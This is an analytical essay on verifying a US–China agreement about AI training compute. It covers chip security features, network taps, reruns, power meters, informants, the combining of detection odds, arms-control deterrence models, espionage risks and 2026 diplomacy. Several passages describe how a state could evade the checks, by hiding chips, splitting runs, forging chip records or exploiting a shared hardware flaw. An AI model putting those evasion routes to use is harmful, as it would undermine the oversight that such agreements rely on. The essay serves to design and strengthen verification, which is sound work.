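| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | A checking processor, and an enclosure that shows signs of any break-in | Opening the enclosure without a trace, or planting a back door in the processor or an update |

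Some of this technology already exists. The H100 has a signing key, and Nvidia has used signed firmware to limit cryptocurrency mining on some of its chips. Usage records would be the easiest of the three to introduce, but someone who stole a chip's key could forge any usage record for that chip.

Unlike taps and reruns, licensing would also work at a hidden site, because a smuggled chip would stop when its licence ran out. But a licence limits only how much a chip can do, so the owner of many licensed chips could still combine them for a forbidden run. Flexible guarantees could address this by checking the whole job, and could also compare a chip's memory with the work its owner had declared.

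The MIRI overview recommends against relying on new chips in the near term, since they take years to develop and neither side could be sure that the other had not sabotaged them. They could still be worth developing for a later agreement, but even then the verifier would need other checks until the millions of existing chips without the new features wore out.

### What researchers have tested

So far, researchers have mostly tested separate parts of the system. The software simulation for *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* processed about 39 million bits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion. Other researchers have built devices that clean up traffic at that speed, but only one party has to trust those devices. Nobody has yet built the gateway, but its designers expect developing a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small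 team of engineers for a few months.

Amodo's H200 pilot is closer to a complete check because it combines taps with the rerun method from *DiFR*, but Amodo has not yet reported any measurements from it. Lucid Computing describes an earlier test site as a single cabinet that lacks the fast network large training runs need and is unsuitable for measuring work across a whole cluster. Its newer site, where a government-funded team attacks the checks, should provide better evidence of how well they withstand a determined prover.

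## Combining imperfect checks into a minimum package

None of the checks available so far could enforce the reference agreement alone. Satellites miss small sites, power meters cover only known sites, and reruns test only work that a prover has recorded. A verifier would combine several checks, because the chance that they all miss the same violation can be much lower than the chance that a single check misses it.

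### How weak checks add up

Suppose three checks have a 40, 50 and 60 per cent chance of detecting a certain violation. If they work independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 12 per cent, so together they have an 88 per cent chance of detecting it. In the simplest deterrence example, deterrence required more than a 50 per cent chance of detection. Neither of the two weaker checks is enough alone, but together they have a 70 per cent chance of detecting the violation, which is above that threshold.

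If the checks fail in the same cases, adding weaker checks to the best one leaves the total detection rate at 60 per cent, because the best check already catches everything the others would.

Real checks usually fall in between. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the violator can get round all three, perhaps because it has a spy in the verifier's planning office, and that the checks are otherwise independent. With the same individual detection rates, the three now catch 76 per cent of violations. Adding more checks that the violator could get round in the same way would never raise this above 80 per cent.

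A verifier can reduce shared failures by using different equipment, suppliers and people for each check. Baker and colleagues also suggest keeping some technical details secret and making others public so that outsiders can look for flaws.

The Oxford-led study *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways of combining checks. In parallel verification, each check looks for the violation separately. In the study's example, a violator with a 20 per cent chance of getting past one check and a 5 per cent chance of getting past another has a 1 per cent chance of getting past both. In compound verification, one check protects another's weak point. For example, a chip's signed records are weak evidence if the prover can open the chip and steal its key, so the verifier monitors the chip from the factory onwards. The monitoring doesn't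 show what the chip computes, but it makes the records harder to forge.

Extra checks also have to cover the route that a sensible violator would choose. In the earlier weakest-link example, that route was a hidden site, which searches found only 30 per cent of the time. Adding a whistleblower programme with an independent 30 per cent chance of exposing any violation would raise the chance of detection to 51 per cent, just enough to deter the violator in the simplest case.

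A violator could also split a run between a declared site and a hidden one, keeping each part too small to notice. Baker and colleagues suggest that verifiers therefore aim to detect undeclared work smaller than the compute threshold. If the threshold were 10²⁶ FLOP, the verifier would try to detect half that amount at each kind of site.

### The six layers

Baker and colleagues group the most promising checks into six layers, three technical and three based on people. They consider the layers largely independent and think each one, if fully developed, could verify compliance without the others. The shared failures in the table are inferences from how the layers work.

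| Layer | What it would check | What could defeat it together with other layers | Research still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | What each chip ran, using signed records | Chips missing from the register | Security hardware that outsiders have tested, and a way to compare a finished chip with its design |
| Network taps | Whether data passing between chips fits the declared work | Missing chips, or a compromised analysis cluster | Suitable taps, and software that can interpret the traffic |
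| Power meters and other sensors, with reruns | Whether declared jobs are genuine and account for the chips' time | Missing chips, or a compromised analysis cluster | Tests for records designed to fool a rerun, and better predictions of a job's power use |
| Whistleblower programmes | Anything that staff know and will report | A small, loyal team | None listed |
| Interviews | Anything that staff give away | A small, loyal team | None listed |
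| National intelligence | Anything that spies, intercepted messages or hacking can reveal | A small, loyal team with good security | None listed |

The most serious weakness of all the technical layers is that the verifier cannot attach a meter or a tap to a chip it has not found. To cover hidden sites, each layer must either track chips from the factory or use chips and servers that block forbidden work. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that such chips provide only partial redundancy, because someone must first find the factories and perhaps the older clusters.

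To show how many potential informants a large project has, Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in papers on GPT-4 (287), Llama 3 (529) and Gemini (1,254). A secret project might need fewer, and they expect the number to fall as AI takes over more of the engineering. Some people would still have to run the organisation and maintain the data centres.

The two groups of layers also support each other. To defeat a technical check, a state might need engineers to find a flaw in a chip, technicians to tamper with equipment or factory staff to alter a design. One expert Baker and colleagues interviewed said that changing an existing chip's design normally takes several levels of approval, so many people at the manufacturer would know. A state that evades the technical checks may therefore create more potential informants.

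Baker and colleagues list no research problems for the people-based layers, partly because their work is unclassified. For the technical layers, they recommend pilot projects, then attacks by expert testers, and only then large-scale manufacture. Most of the problems on their list had received little or no work by early 2025. Kimpson, Cankaya and others have since begun work on power measurement, taps and exact reruns, but no one has tested a complete layer against a determined state.

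Hardware security badly needs this testing. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and related security technology. A flaw in a chip's circuits usually cannot be repaired after manufacture.

### A more pessimistic starting point

Harack and colleagues deliberately chose assumptions that make verification harder. They assumed that states could train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms might quickly reduce the computation needed. They also assumed that armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to cover this work.

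Under these assumptions, they judge that states cannot yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues are similarly hopeful about the long run. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, although the two groups know each other's work and share a co-author, Miles Brundage, so their conclusions are not fully independent.

The proposals differ over how much to rely on informants. Harack and colleagues think whistleblower programmes could be useful for academic research in open societies, but would not rely on them to regulate armies or secret government projects. A government could keep such a project away from anyone in the programme, or threaten participants' families. Baker and colleagues also call the reliability of verification layers that depend on people unclear. For a secret government training run, a verifier would be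 prudent to treat informants as a bonus and not assume any particular probability that they will expose it. But the verifier needs informants most at hidden sites, because its other checks are weakest there.

For the technical checks, Harack and colleagues propose two systems that could run side by side. One uses the confidential computing features of existing chips, and the other uses new devices in the network. Breaking into the chips would not defeat the network devices, but both systems rely on the same kind of neutral data centre to analyse the results. If they shared one and someone compromised it, both could fail together, so multiplying their separate chances of failure would underestimate the chance that both fail.

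Harack and colleagues also consider a perfect system that covers only 80 per cent of a state's hardware. They say how much this gap should worry a verifier depends on the agreement's purpose. Under the reference agreement, it should worry a verifier a lot, because if the state had a million H100s, the unchecked 200,000 could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about two weeks.

### One violator among 500 sites

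False alarms also add up when a verifier combines checks. Suppose that it monitors 500 sites, one of which is cheating, with a check that flags the violator 87 per cent of the time. If the false-alarm rate is 1 per cent, the check will also flag about five of the 499 compliant sites. The chance that a flagged site is guilty is

0.87 / (0.87 + 4.99)

or about 15 per cent. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, the expected number of false flags falls to 0.5 and the chance of guilt rises to about 64 per cent.

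Those last figures are close to what the simulated power-meter detector achieved in a day against the disguise that was hardest to detect, at a site that had declared no training.

The calculation also assumes that somebody is cheating. If the chance of that is only 50 per cent, the chance that a flagged site is where the cheating is happening is 8 per cent with the higher false-alarm rate and 47 per cent with the lower one. A verifier with good reasons to trust the other side should therefore worry less about an alarm.

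Treating every alarm as an accusation would make matters worse. The three checks that together caught 88 per cent of violations might each have a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. If they were independent, they would wrongly flag about 15 of the 499 compliant sites, and a flagged site would have only a 6 per cent chance of being in violation.

#### Using a second check

A better approach is to use the first check to decide where to look more closely. Suppose that the verifier follows each flag with a different check, such as rerunning a sample of the site's recorded jobs. This second check catches a violator 80 per cent of the time and wrongly flags a compliant site 2 per cent of the time. Odds make the effect easy to calculate:

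- Before any check, the odds that a particular site is guilty are 1 to 499.
- A flag from the first check is 87 times as likely at a guilty site as at a compliant one (87 per cent against 1 per cent), so the odds become 87 to 499, or about 15 per cent.
- A flag from the second check is 40 times as likely at a guilty site (80 per cent against 2 per cent), so the odds become 3,480 to 499, or about 87 per cent.

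The verifier has to make the expensive second check at only about six sites instead of 500, but requiring both checks to agree reduces the chance of catching the violator from 87 to about 70 per cent. If deterrence requires a higher chance, the verifier should make the first check more sensitive and accept more follow-up work.

The second check should not be one that the same innocent activity can trigger. A permitted scientific program with a regular rhythm could set off one power meter, and would probably set off a second meter too. If the second check also flagged half of the sites that the first had wrongly flagged, only 22 per cent of the sites flagged twice would be guilty. Reruns or a visit could distinguish the scientific program from training because they examine the work itself.

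Baker and colleagues suggest first asking for clarification. If the answer does not settle the matter, the verifier could sample more jobs, interview more staff or send inspectors to the suspicious site. Nuclear inspectors sometimes recount a facility's entire stock of material, which is slow and expensive. The prospect of such an investigation gives operators a reason to keep accurate records. If doubts remain, the verifier could ask for temporary access to information it would not normally see.

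### How long each change would take

Inspectors can start work long before new chips are ready. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) compares ways of adding checks to AI hardware. Software is the quickest to introduce, followed by changes to firmware, but both rely on the limited security of existing chips. Firmware changes would also need manufacturers' help, because secure chips accept only firmware the manufacturer has signed.

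| Change | Published estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections, chip counts and cameras | Almost immediately | MIRI |
| Devices outside the chips | Perhaps several months of focused effort | Harack and colleagues |
| A system for a few important data centres | About one year | Harack and colleagues |
| A stronger system covering more chips | One to three years of intense effort | Harack and colleagues |
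| Secure processors and enclosures added to existing chips or servers | One to three years | *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* |
| New chips with stronger security | Two to five years | *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* |
| New chips replacing old ones at the frontier | 3.7 to 7.9 years | Petrie and Aarne |

Estimates for new chips differ partly because they assume different useful lifetimes for old ones. Petrie and Aarne allow one to four years to change all the leading chip designs, then another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop mattering for frontier AI.

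Even their estimate may be too short for the reference agreement. Old H100s may still be able to finish a run at the threshold after they become uncompetitive at the frontier. If 5 per cent of them failed each year, about two-thirds would still work after 7.9 years. A slowdown in chip production would also make old chips matter for longer, because fewer new ones would replace them.

These times run from the start of a serious effort by governments and manufacturers. Petrie and Aarne wanted their system ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the huge data centres then being planned. Researchers were still testing single racks in late 2026, so that date now looks unlikely.

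### Three candidate packages

The three packages below are for the reference agreement. They draw on the cited work, but none of its authors has proposed them in exactly this form. The retrofit package adds to the inspection package, and the new-chip package adds to both.

| | Inspection package | Retrofit package | New-chip package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could start within | Months | One year at a few sites, one to three years more widely | About four to eight years |
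| Main additions | Declarations, chip counts, surprise visits, power meters, satellites and informants | Network taps, better-placed sensors and a sealed cluster for reruns | Chips that sign records of their work and stop without a licence |
| Would probably deter | Moving many declared chips, building a large undisguised site, or a long run at a site reserved for inference | Describing a large training run as inference, or leaving it out of the records | Diverting new chips to a hidden site |
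| Would probably miss | Short runs, and illegal training at sites that also do permitted training | Runs on undeclared chips at hidden sites | Runs on old chips, or on new ones whose protection someone has broken |
| Weakest part | Knowing what declared chips are doing | The count of existing chips | A security flaw shared by millions of chips |

#### The inspection package

Each state would first declare its chips and data centres. Inspectors would count a random sample, install cameras and choose sites for surprise visits by lottery. Simple power meters would monitor sites reserved for inference. Whistleblowers, interviews, satellites and national intelligence would help search for anything these checks do not cover.

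Chips that already have confidential computing could also sign records of the software they load. Petrie and Aarne think such records could help until better hardware arrives, but doubt the records would withstand a sophisticated state with unrestricted physical access to the chips. They suggest adding tamper-evident seals and separate sensors, and having intelligence agencies look for attempts to cheat. As of April 2025, when they wrote, Nvidia's confidential computing worked only within a single server, which is far too small for a run near the threshold.

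The package would deter long violations better than short ones. If inspectors visited a random tenth of the sites each month, they would have about a 61 per cent chance of visiting the site of a 289-day training run at least once while it was under way, but only about a 10 per cent chance for a 29-day run. They might also miss the violation during a visit, since legal and illegal training use the same equipment. If each visit had a 50 per cent chance of exposing it, the chance of detecting the longer run would fall to about 37 per cent.

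This problem makes the checks on declared chips the weakest part of the package. A state with millions of declared chips could run illegal training in a data centre that was also doing permitted training. A power meter could not measure the illegal run precisely enough to detect it, and the state might be able to forge the chips' records. The parties could reduce the risk by reserving as many sites as possible for inference and visiting the others more often.

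#### The retrofit package

The retrofit package is closest to what engineers mean by a minimum system. According to *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, a LessWrong post, researchers have mostly agreed on a "minimum viable product". The prover would declare its work, and the verifier would check it using both devices added to existing data centres and a cluster that can send out very little data. The sealed room and network taps in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* follow the same plan.

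Reruns and taps would make it hard to falsely describe a large run as inference or leave it out of the records. But Baker and colleagues say that precise measurements might require a sensor or tap for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of devices. One for each rack would be cheaper but less precise.

The main weakness would then be hidden sites. In the comments on *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft of a similar design, a reader objected that rival governments would at least need chip tracking that both sides trusted, because a government could build data centres unknown to the verifier. The reply called this a very important problem, but said it was outside the design's scope and that its solutions were more political than technical. The retrofit package could therefore catch almost every violation at declared sites and still fail to deter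 a state that had hidden 10,000 chips before the opening count.

#### The new-chip package

Licences would reduce that risk for new chips, but the verifier would still have to look for old ones for many years.

A minimum package might also have to consider gaming chips, which a register covering only data-centre chips would not include. Baker and colleagues calculate that 100 high-end gaming chips have the same theoretical computing power as 33 H100s, so about 30,000 would match 10,000 H100s. Training a large model on gaming chips would be much less efficient, however, because they have less memory and slower connections.

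The biggest danger is a flaw that a violator could exploit on every chip of the same design. If the violator learned how to remove the licence check cheaply, it could run a whole hidden cluster without licences. The verifier should therefore keep the taps and inspections after the new chips arrive. A state might also refuse to depend on a rival's chips, because whoever controls the licences could switch off that state's data centres.

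### Whether to start with a partial system

The inspection package could start soon but would leave large gaps. Waiting for better equipment would leave a larger gap in the meantime, because more unregistered chips ship every month. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024. Early inspections could also provide the records of normal power use that later detectors need.

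The strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones, which supports starting early. Harack and colleagues recommend introducing an agreement gradually because states fear sudden shifts in power. For example, a state could give its rival a cryptographic commitment to a list of its sensitive sites, then reveal individual entries later or when challenged. The delay could shrink as trust grew, but at first a false list might go undetected for a long time. The parties could also exempt a few sites initially and reduce the number later.

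The case for waiting is that much of the technology is not ready. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that the vast majority of the methods it covers need years of research. A weak system might reassure an honest government while a cheating government exploited the gaps.

This false confidence could be dangerous, because the government might cut its intelligence work or slow its own AI programme. In the earlier example, the government initially sees a 30 per cent chance that its rival is cheating. If it believes its checks would catch 90 per cent of cheating, and they find nothing, it will be about 96 per cent sure that the rival is honest. If the checks really catch only 40 per cent, it should be about 80 per cent sure. If the rival has learned how to defeat them completely, it should still be only 70 per cent sure.

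Governments can guard against this by testing the whole system. A few officials from both states could secretly arrange ten harmless training runs that break the rules, without telling the inspectors. If the checks really catch 90 per cent of violations, they would have less than a one in 6,000 chance of catching four or fewer of the ten, so a result that low would be strong evidence that the estimate was inflated. The test would be a weaker measure of how well the checks detect hidden sites, which are much harder to imitate, or disguises that only a rival knows.

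How reliable the checks must be also depends on what the states give up. The reference agreement doesn't limit anyone's training, so if a violation is missed, the other state loses only a warning. The states could reasonably start with the inspection package if both kept gathering their own intelligence. A pause is riskier because a cheating state can catch up or pull ahead while an honest one has stopped. Before agreeing to a pause, governments would need the retrofit equipment, much better evidence about hidden chips, and tests in which skilled attackers had tried to defeat the equipment and hide chips.

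## Secrecy, intrusion and the politics of acceptance

This equipment can catch violations only if a government lets its rival install it. Inspectors who enter a data centre to check for illegal training may also learn how the other state's best laboratory works, or which buildings to attack in a war. Governments have often chosen an arms race over taking that risk.

### How much inspection two rivals can accept

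The condition for deterrence sets a minimum detection probability. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) adds a maximum. In the paper's model, one state might arm in secret while another monitors it. More access makes secret arming easier to detect, but it also gives the monitoring state information that would help it in a war or an arms race. If the monitoring state learns enough, it does better by breaking the agreement and using what it knows. The other state foresees this and refuses access.

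If states value future gains as much as present ones, the model's condition for deterring secret arming is

(λ + τ(1 − λ))S ≥ λT − k

Here τ is the probability of detection in each period, and λ is the probability that secret arming succeeds in that period. Success is worth T more to the violator than being caught and punished, and each attempt costs k. S is the largest reward the other state can offer for compliance, which it can afford because both sides avoid the cost of a race. The violator loses this reward if it succeeds, because everyone then sees the new weapons, or if it fails and the other state detects the attempt.

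Suppose that λ is 0.1, T is 50, k is 1 and S is 10. Cheating then brings no net gain if the detection probability is at least 33 per cent. To find the highest detection probability both states can accept, suppose that the agreement is worth 10 to the monitoring state. Suppose also that as its access to the other side's sites goes from none to full, the value of breaking the agreement and racing rises evenly from 6 to 14, and the detection probability rises evenly from zero to 100 per cent. Once the detection probability passes 50 per cent, the monitoring state would rather race. The two states can therefore accept any level of inspection that gives a detection probability between 33 and 50 per cent.

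If T doubles, the minimum level of inspection rises to 89 per cent while the maximum stays at 50. No level is then both strict enough for one side and safe enough for the other, so the states race, even though an agreement would have left both better off.

Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, some agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, the other state would respond to cheating as quickly as it would have responded to open arming, so a violator would gain nothing from having signed. This partly answers critics who think the gains from winning in AI are too large for any agreement to hold. But the model has no false alarms, and the proof requires monitoring that can be made as good as necessary, which no existing check on AI chips comes close to providing.

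Iraq shows how the trade-off can mislead both sides. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. According to Coe and Vaynman, it still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Other governments could not be sure the weapons were gone, and this contributed to the 2003 war. Parties to an AI agreement could make the same mistake if they treated every refusal of access as proof of a violation.

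Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have revealed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it feared German rearmament. The most successful agreement of the period covered only large warships, which spies could count. Most Cold War agreements also dealt with weapons that each side could monitor from outside.

Other scholars put more blame on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks can block agreements because inspections strict enough to satisfy them would usually be too dangerous for the other side. The arms races Coe and Vaynman studied account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries. A severe trade-off arose at some point in each of the three periods, but it may not have caused every failed negotiation.

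### Where AI data centres fall

How much an inspection exposes depends partly on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) sorts 24 military technologies by distinguishability, which is how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones, and integration, which is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses are hard to tell apart, and a close look reveals more secrets when the technology is widely used.

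| | Narrow range of uses | Used throughout the armed forces and economy |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements with limited inspection |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear technology: agreements with intensive inspection | Drones, cyber weapons and space systems: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom-right corner a "dead zone". In their view, technology, the balance of power and domestic politics all affect whether states cooperate.

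Daley places large AI clusters in the middle, but their position depends on what the verifier checks. A limit on the number or size of large data centres would resemble a limit on warships. A limit on what the chips compute would be much closer to the dead zone, because an operator can switch a cluster from serving customers to training a model by loading different software. Vaynman and Volpe count the speed of such conversion as part of distinguishability.

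Two rivals could therefore cap their largest data centres using little more than satellites and spies. The reference agreement needs more access because it covers training runs. Better tools, such as a power meter that helps distinguish training from other uses, can make access less of an obstacle. A state could also keep military work out of the buildings that inspectors enter, but then nobody would check the buildings where that work is done.

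### Why better monitoring can make agreement harder

Daley argues that these problems make each other worse. A state that fears espionage restricts what monitors can see, which makes its rival less sure that the state is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival country use this doubt to demand a higher standard of verification, since the adequate level is a political judgement. A higher standard requires more access, which makes the first state more afraid of espionage.

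AI can speed up the discovery of secrets in verification data, because software that finds violations can also draw conclusions from innocent records. Regular reports of total chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and patterns of failure might show how reliable a country's computing is. The inspected state also has to consider what a rival could learn from the same data years later, with better software.

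A power meter that can detect the regular power fluctuations of a training run can also show when the run started, how long it lasted and how often it broke down. A rival with a meter at the site where Meta trained Llama 3 could have counted the run's many unplanned stops and learned a good deal about Meta's engineering without seeing any code.

Suppose that, in the earlier example, better software raises the value of racing with full access from 14 to 20. The highest acceptable detection probability then falls from 50 to 29 per cent, below the 33 per cent needed for deterrence, so agreement becomes impossible. But if the same software also doubles the chance of detection from any given amount of access, the maximum rises to 57 per cent, and the states have more room to agree than they did before the software improved.

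The effect of better monitoring therefore depends on whether it improves detection more than it improves spying. Daley gives good reasons to expect both, but no measurements showing which is larger.

#### Separating the answer from the secrets

Daley proposes two ways to slow the loop but expects neither to stop it. One is a requirement he calls filterability. Monitoring equipment should separate the answer about compliance from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to confirm what the equipment collected, kept and disclosed. The body running the checks would also have to test how much information leaks when someone asks repeated questions or combines the answers with other data. Daley cites recent work that measured and reduced such leaks in six limited verification tasks, but says nobody knows whether those results would hold across a whole agreement against a hostile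 state.

He also proposes joint testing before governments settle their positions. Government agencies, AI laboratories, chipmakers, cloud companies and independent scientists would find out what each system can detect, what information it leaks and how quickly it gives warning. A panel that both sides trusted could examine the sensitive methods in private and publish only its conclusions and margins of error.

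The precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ideas later used in the verification system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. AI is moving too fast for such a long process, so Daley recommends short rounds of testing, which could begin as unofficial or separate national exercises.

### Designs that reveal only an agreed result

Some of the systems described earlier already aim for filterability. They use commitments and secure rerunning to check a prover's work, and release only an agreed verdict. Harack points out that this has an advantage over human inspectors, who may remember anything they see. Both sides can read a program in full beforehand and confirm that it will not store or send anything except the verdict.

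Such a system could release very little information. If 500 sites each produced one pass-or-fail verdict a week, the verifier would receive 26,000 bits a year, about as much as a page of text.

Even so, a few bits can reveal a lot if the verifier chooses the questions freely. It could ask whether a training run used more than a certain amount of computation, then halve the remaining range with each question. Twenty yes-or-no answers would narrow the size of the run to within a millionth of the original range. The parties would therefore have to fix the questions in advance and limit how often the verifier may ask them.

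Reducing false alarms would protect compliant sites' secrets as well as their reputations, because investigators would want to see more after a failed check. If checks were weekly and 1 per cent of them gave false alarms, 499 compliant sites would face about 260 investigations a year.

These designs help much less with searches for hidden sites. Inspectors following a tip might have to enter a naval base or a weapons factory, and cryptography cannot stop them from seeing what is inside. Coe and Vaynman make a similar point about nuclear weapons. A ban on producing the material for bombs requires inspections at a few large plants, while a ban on turning the material into weapons could require them at many military bases.

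Lowering an AI threshold would have the same effect, because smaller clusters fit into more buildings. Even if sealed rooms and one-way links worked perfectly at declared data centres, Daley's loop would still apply to hidden ones. This is another reason to track chips from the factory, since the verifier has less reason to ask to see inside a military base with every chip it can account for.

### The diplomatic price of each measure

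Governments would have to weigh what each measure detects against what it reveals and how a hostile state could abuse it. The table assumes that each measure works as intended, except in entries that mention abuse.

| Measure | Who must consent | What it exposes | How someone could abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | Nobody | Where large sites are, and how fast they are growing | A rival could use the images to choose targets |
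| Declarations | The state, and companies through national law | Numbers of chips, owners and the timing of large runs | A rival could estimate spare capacity, or a government could put pressure on its own companies |
| Power meters | The state and the site's operator | When the chips are busy, and the rhythm and length of training | A rival could study a laboratory's work patterns |
| Network taps and reruns | The same parties, and owners of the models and data | Ideally only a verdict | Someone who broke into the system could steal models or read users' conversations |
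| Resident inspectors | The state and the laboratory | Anything they see or hear | An intelligence service could place spies among them |
| On-chip controls | Chipmakers, and the states whose companies buy the chips | Where a chip is, or how much work it does | Whoever controls the keys could track chips or switch them off |

Satellites are politically the cheapest because states already use them without asking. They also reveal the least about what chips are doing.

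Declarations also look inexpensive, and they may expose less than governments fear. Writers from the Institute for Progress argue in Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that leading companies in both countries probably already know most industry-wide technical figures, so publishing them would hardly change the balance between the two. The argument is less convincing for a full list of chips and sites, which could show a rival what to attack or restrict.

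Governments may not have the information they would need to declare. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper *Delo*, says that no US federal law requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. China's government has more power over its companies, but it divides oversight among several agencies, and many of China's best technical experts work at private institutes that cannot demand access to a company's models. Both states would probably need new domestic rules before they could declare accurately.

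Taps and reruns need far more trust, even if they work well and release only a verdict. American companies already worry about Chinese competitors copying their models. In September, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to train models on the output of American ones, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. China called the accusation groundless. A laboratory that believes the accusation would be unlikely to want Chinese equipment on its network, even if engineers had approved the design.

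Resident inspectors would be even harder to accept, because neither country yet requires companies to host them from its own regulators. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed putting independent evaluators inside AI companies with the same access as employees. The China technology analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* that Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but the rules give outside evaluators no continuing role in a laboratory while it develops a model. Domestic evaluators could be a useful trial, because a company that refuses a resident inspector from its own country is unlikely to accept one from a rival.

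Other countries would have to agree too. Daley treats the two-state agreement as a simplification, since a real one would depend on every state that hosts the relevant chips or cloud services. For example, inspectors at chip factories in Taiwan would need its permission, and Taiwan might well refuse inspectors sent by Beijing. An international body could make this easier, though China and Taiwan would still have to agree on its staff.

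#### Misusing the power to inspect

A verifier could do harm without stealing anything. Suppose it may order a site to wipe its machines whenever it suspects a violation. Each wipe would interrupt the site's work, so a hostile verifier could feign suspicion to slow its rival down. The parties could limit how many wipes each side may order per year, but a violator would be safer once it had seen the other side use up its quota.

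Governments could also turn these powers on their own people. A government with a chip register would know which companies and universities had significant computing power. Interviews and financial searches meant to find secret projects could help it watch researchers it distrusted. Taps that sample users' conversations could be worse, particularly if the host government gained access to the sealed room, and those users would have had no say in the agreement.

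If the verifier deleted data quickly and let the inspected company keep its own record of every request, abuse would be easier to notice. However, the evidence would also be harder to check later, because a verifier that has deleted its records may be unable to show other governments why it raised an alarm.

### China's objections to tracked chips

On-chip controls have already caused a dispute. In July 2025, the White House recommended export controls that would verify the location of advanced AI chips. McCarthy and Mattingly report in *Nvidia and AMD will give US 15% of China sales* that China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia later that month over "tracking and positioning" and "remote shutdown" capabilities. The dispute concerned the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with US export limits.

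In August, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, claimed that Nvidia's H20 chip could contain "backdoors", hidden ways for outsiders to gain access, and added that Chinese customers could choose not to buy it. Nvidia has repeatedly denied that its chips have backdoors, spyware or kill switches, and said that building them in would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors".

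Nvidia's representatives privately told Bill Foster that tracking was possible, which is consistent with the company's denial because a company may be able to add a feature but not have added it. Chinese officials might still worry about what a future law or software update would add. McCarthy and Mattingly note that the United States has raised similar fears about equipment from Huawei.

The objection is much stronger against licences than against location checks. A location check shows the verifier roughly where a chip is, while a licence that expires is a remote shutdown by design, even if nobody sends the chip a signal.

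Sharing control of the licences does not solve the problem. If China could renew the licences for its own chips without American approval, the licences would not restrain it. If renewal needed approval from both governments, Washington could still shut down Chinese data centres by refusing to sign. An automatic system that renewed licences under agreed rules would be safer, but both sides would have to trust whoever ran it and believe that the other could not interfere with it.

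Fewer Chinese data centres may depend on American chips in future. According to Reuters, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chips they may buy under licence, as they tried to develop their own. Controls built only into American chips would then cover a shrinking share of China's computing power. Chinese chipmakers would have to add equivalent controls, and American officials would have as much reason to suspect those as China has to suspect Nvidia's.

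### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments have begun to talk about AI risks but have not agreed to any verification. Their clearest earlier agreement was in November 2024, when Xi Jinping and President Biden endorsed human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Official talks on AI safety then stopped. Xi and President Trump revived the idea at their Beijing summit in May 2026. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that China announced a new dialogue as a formal result of the summit, while the United States initially issued no matching statement.

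On 20 September, Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other about AI incidents that could affect national security. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the talks left out export controls on chips. Leaving them out may have made progress easier, but an agreement based on counting chips would have to bring export controls back into the talks.

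Trump and Xi accepted the idea in Washington four days later. According to a White House fact sheet in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), they set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to create a communication channel for incidents. The fact sheet calls AI "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term.

Trump was less keen on sharing information. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that he told reporters, "I'm not looking to open it up," and said the United States led by at least a year. This supports one of Daley's doubts about the reference agreement. A state that is behind may welcome an exchange of warnings, but one that expects to stay ahead has less to gain from it.

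VOA (2026) reported that the incident channel was still not working by mid-November and that the two sides relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. Bessent said he expected the next meeting to include an exchange of good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

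#### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the annual Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this.

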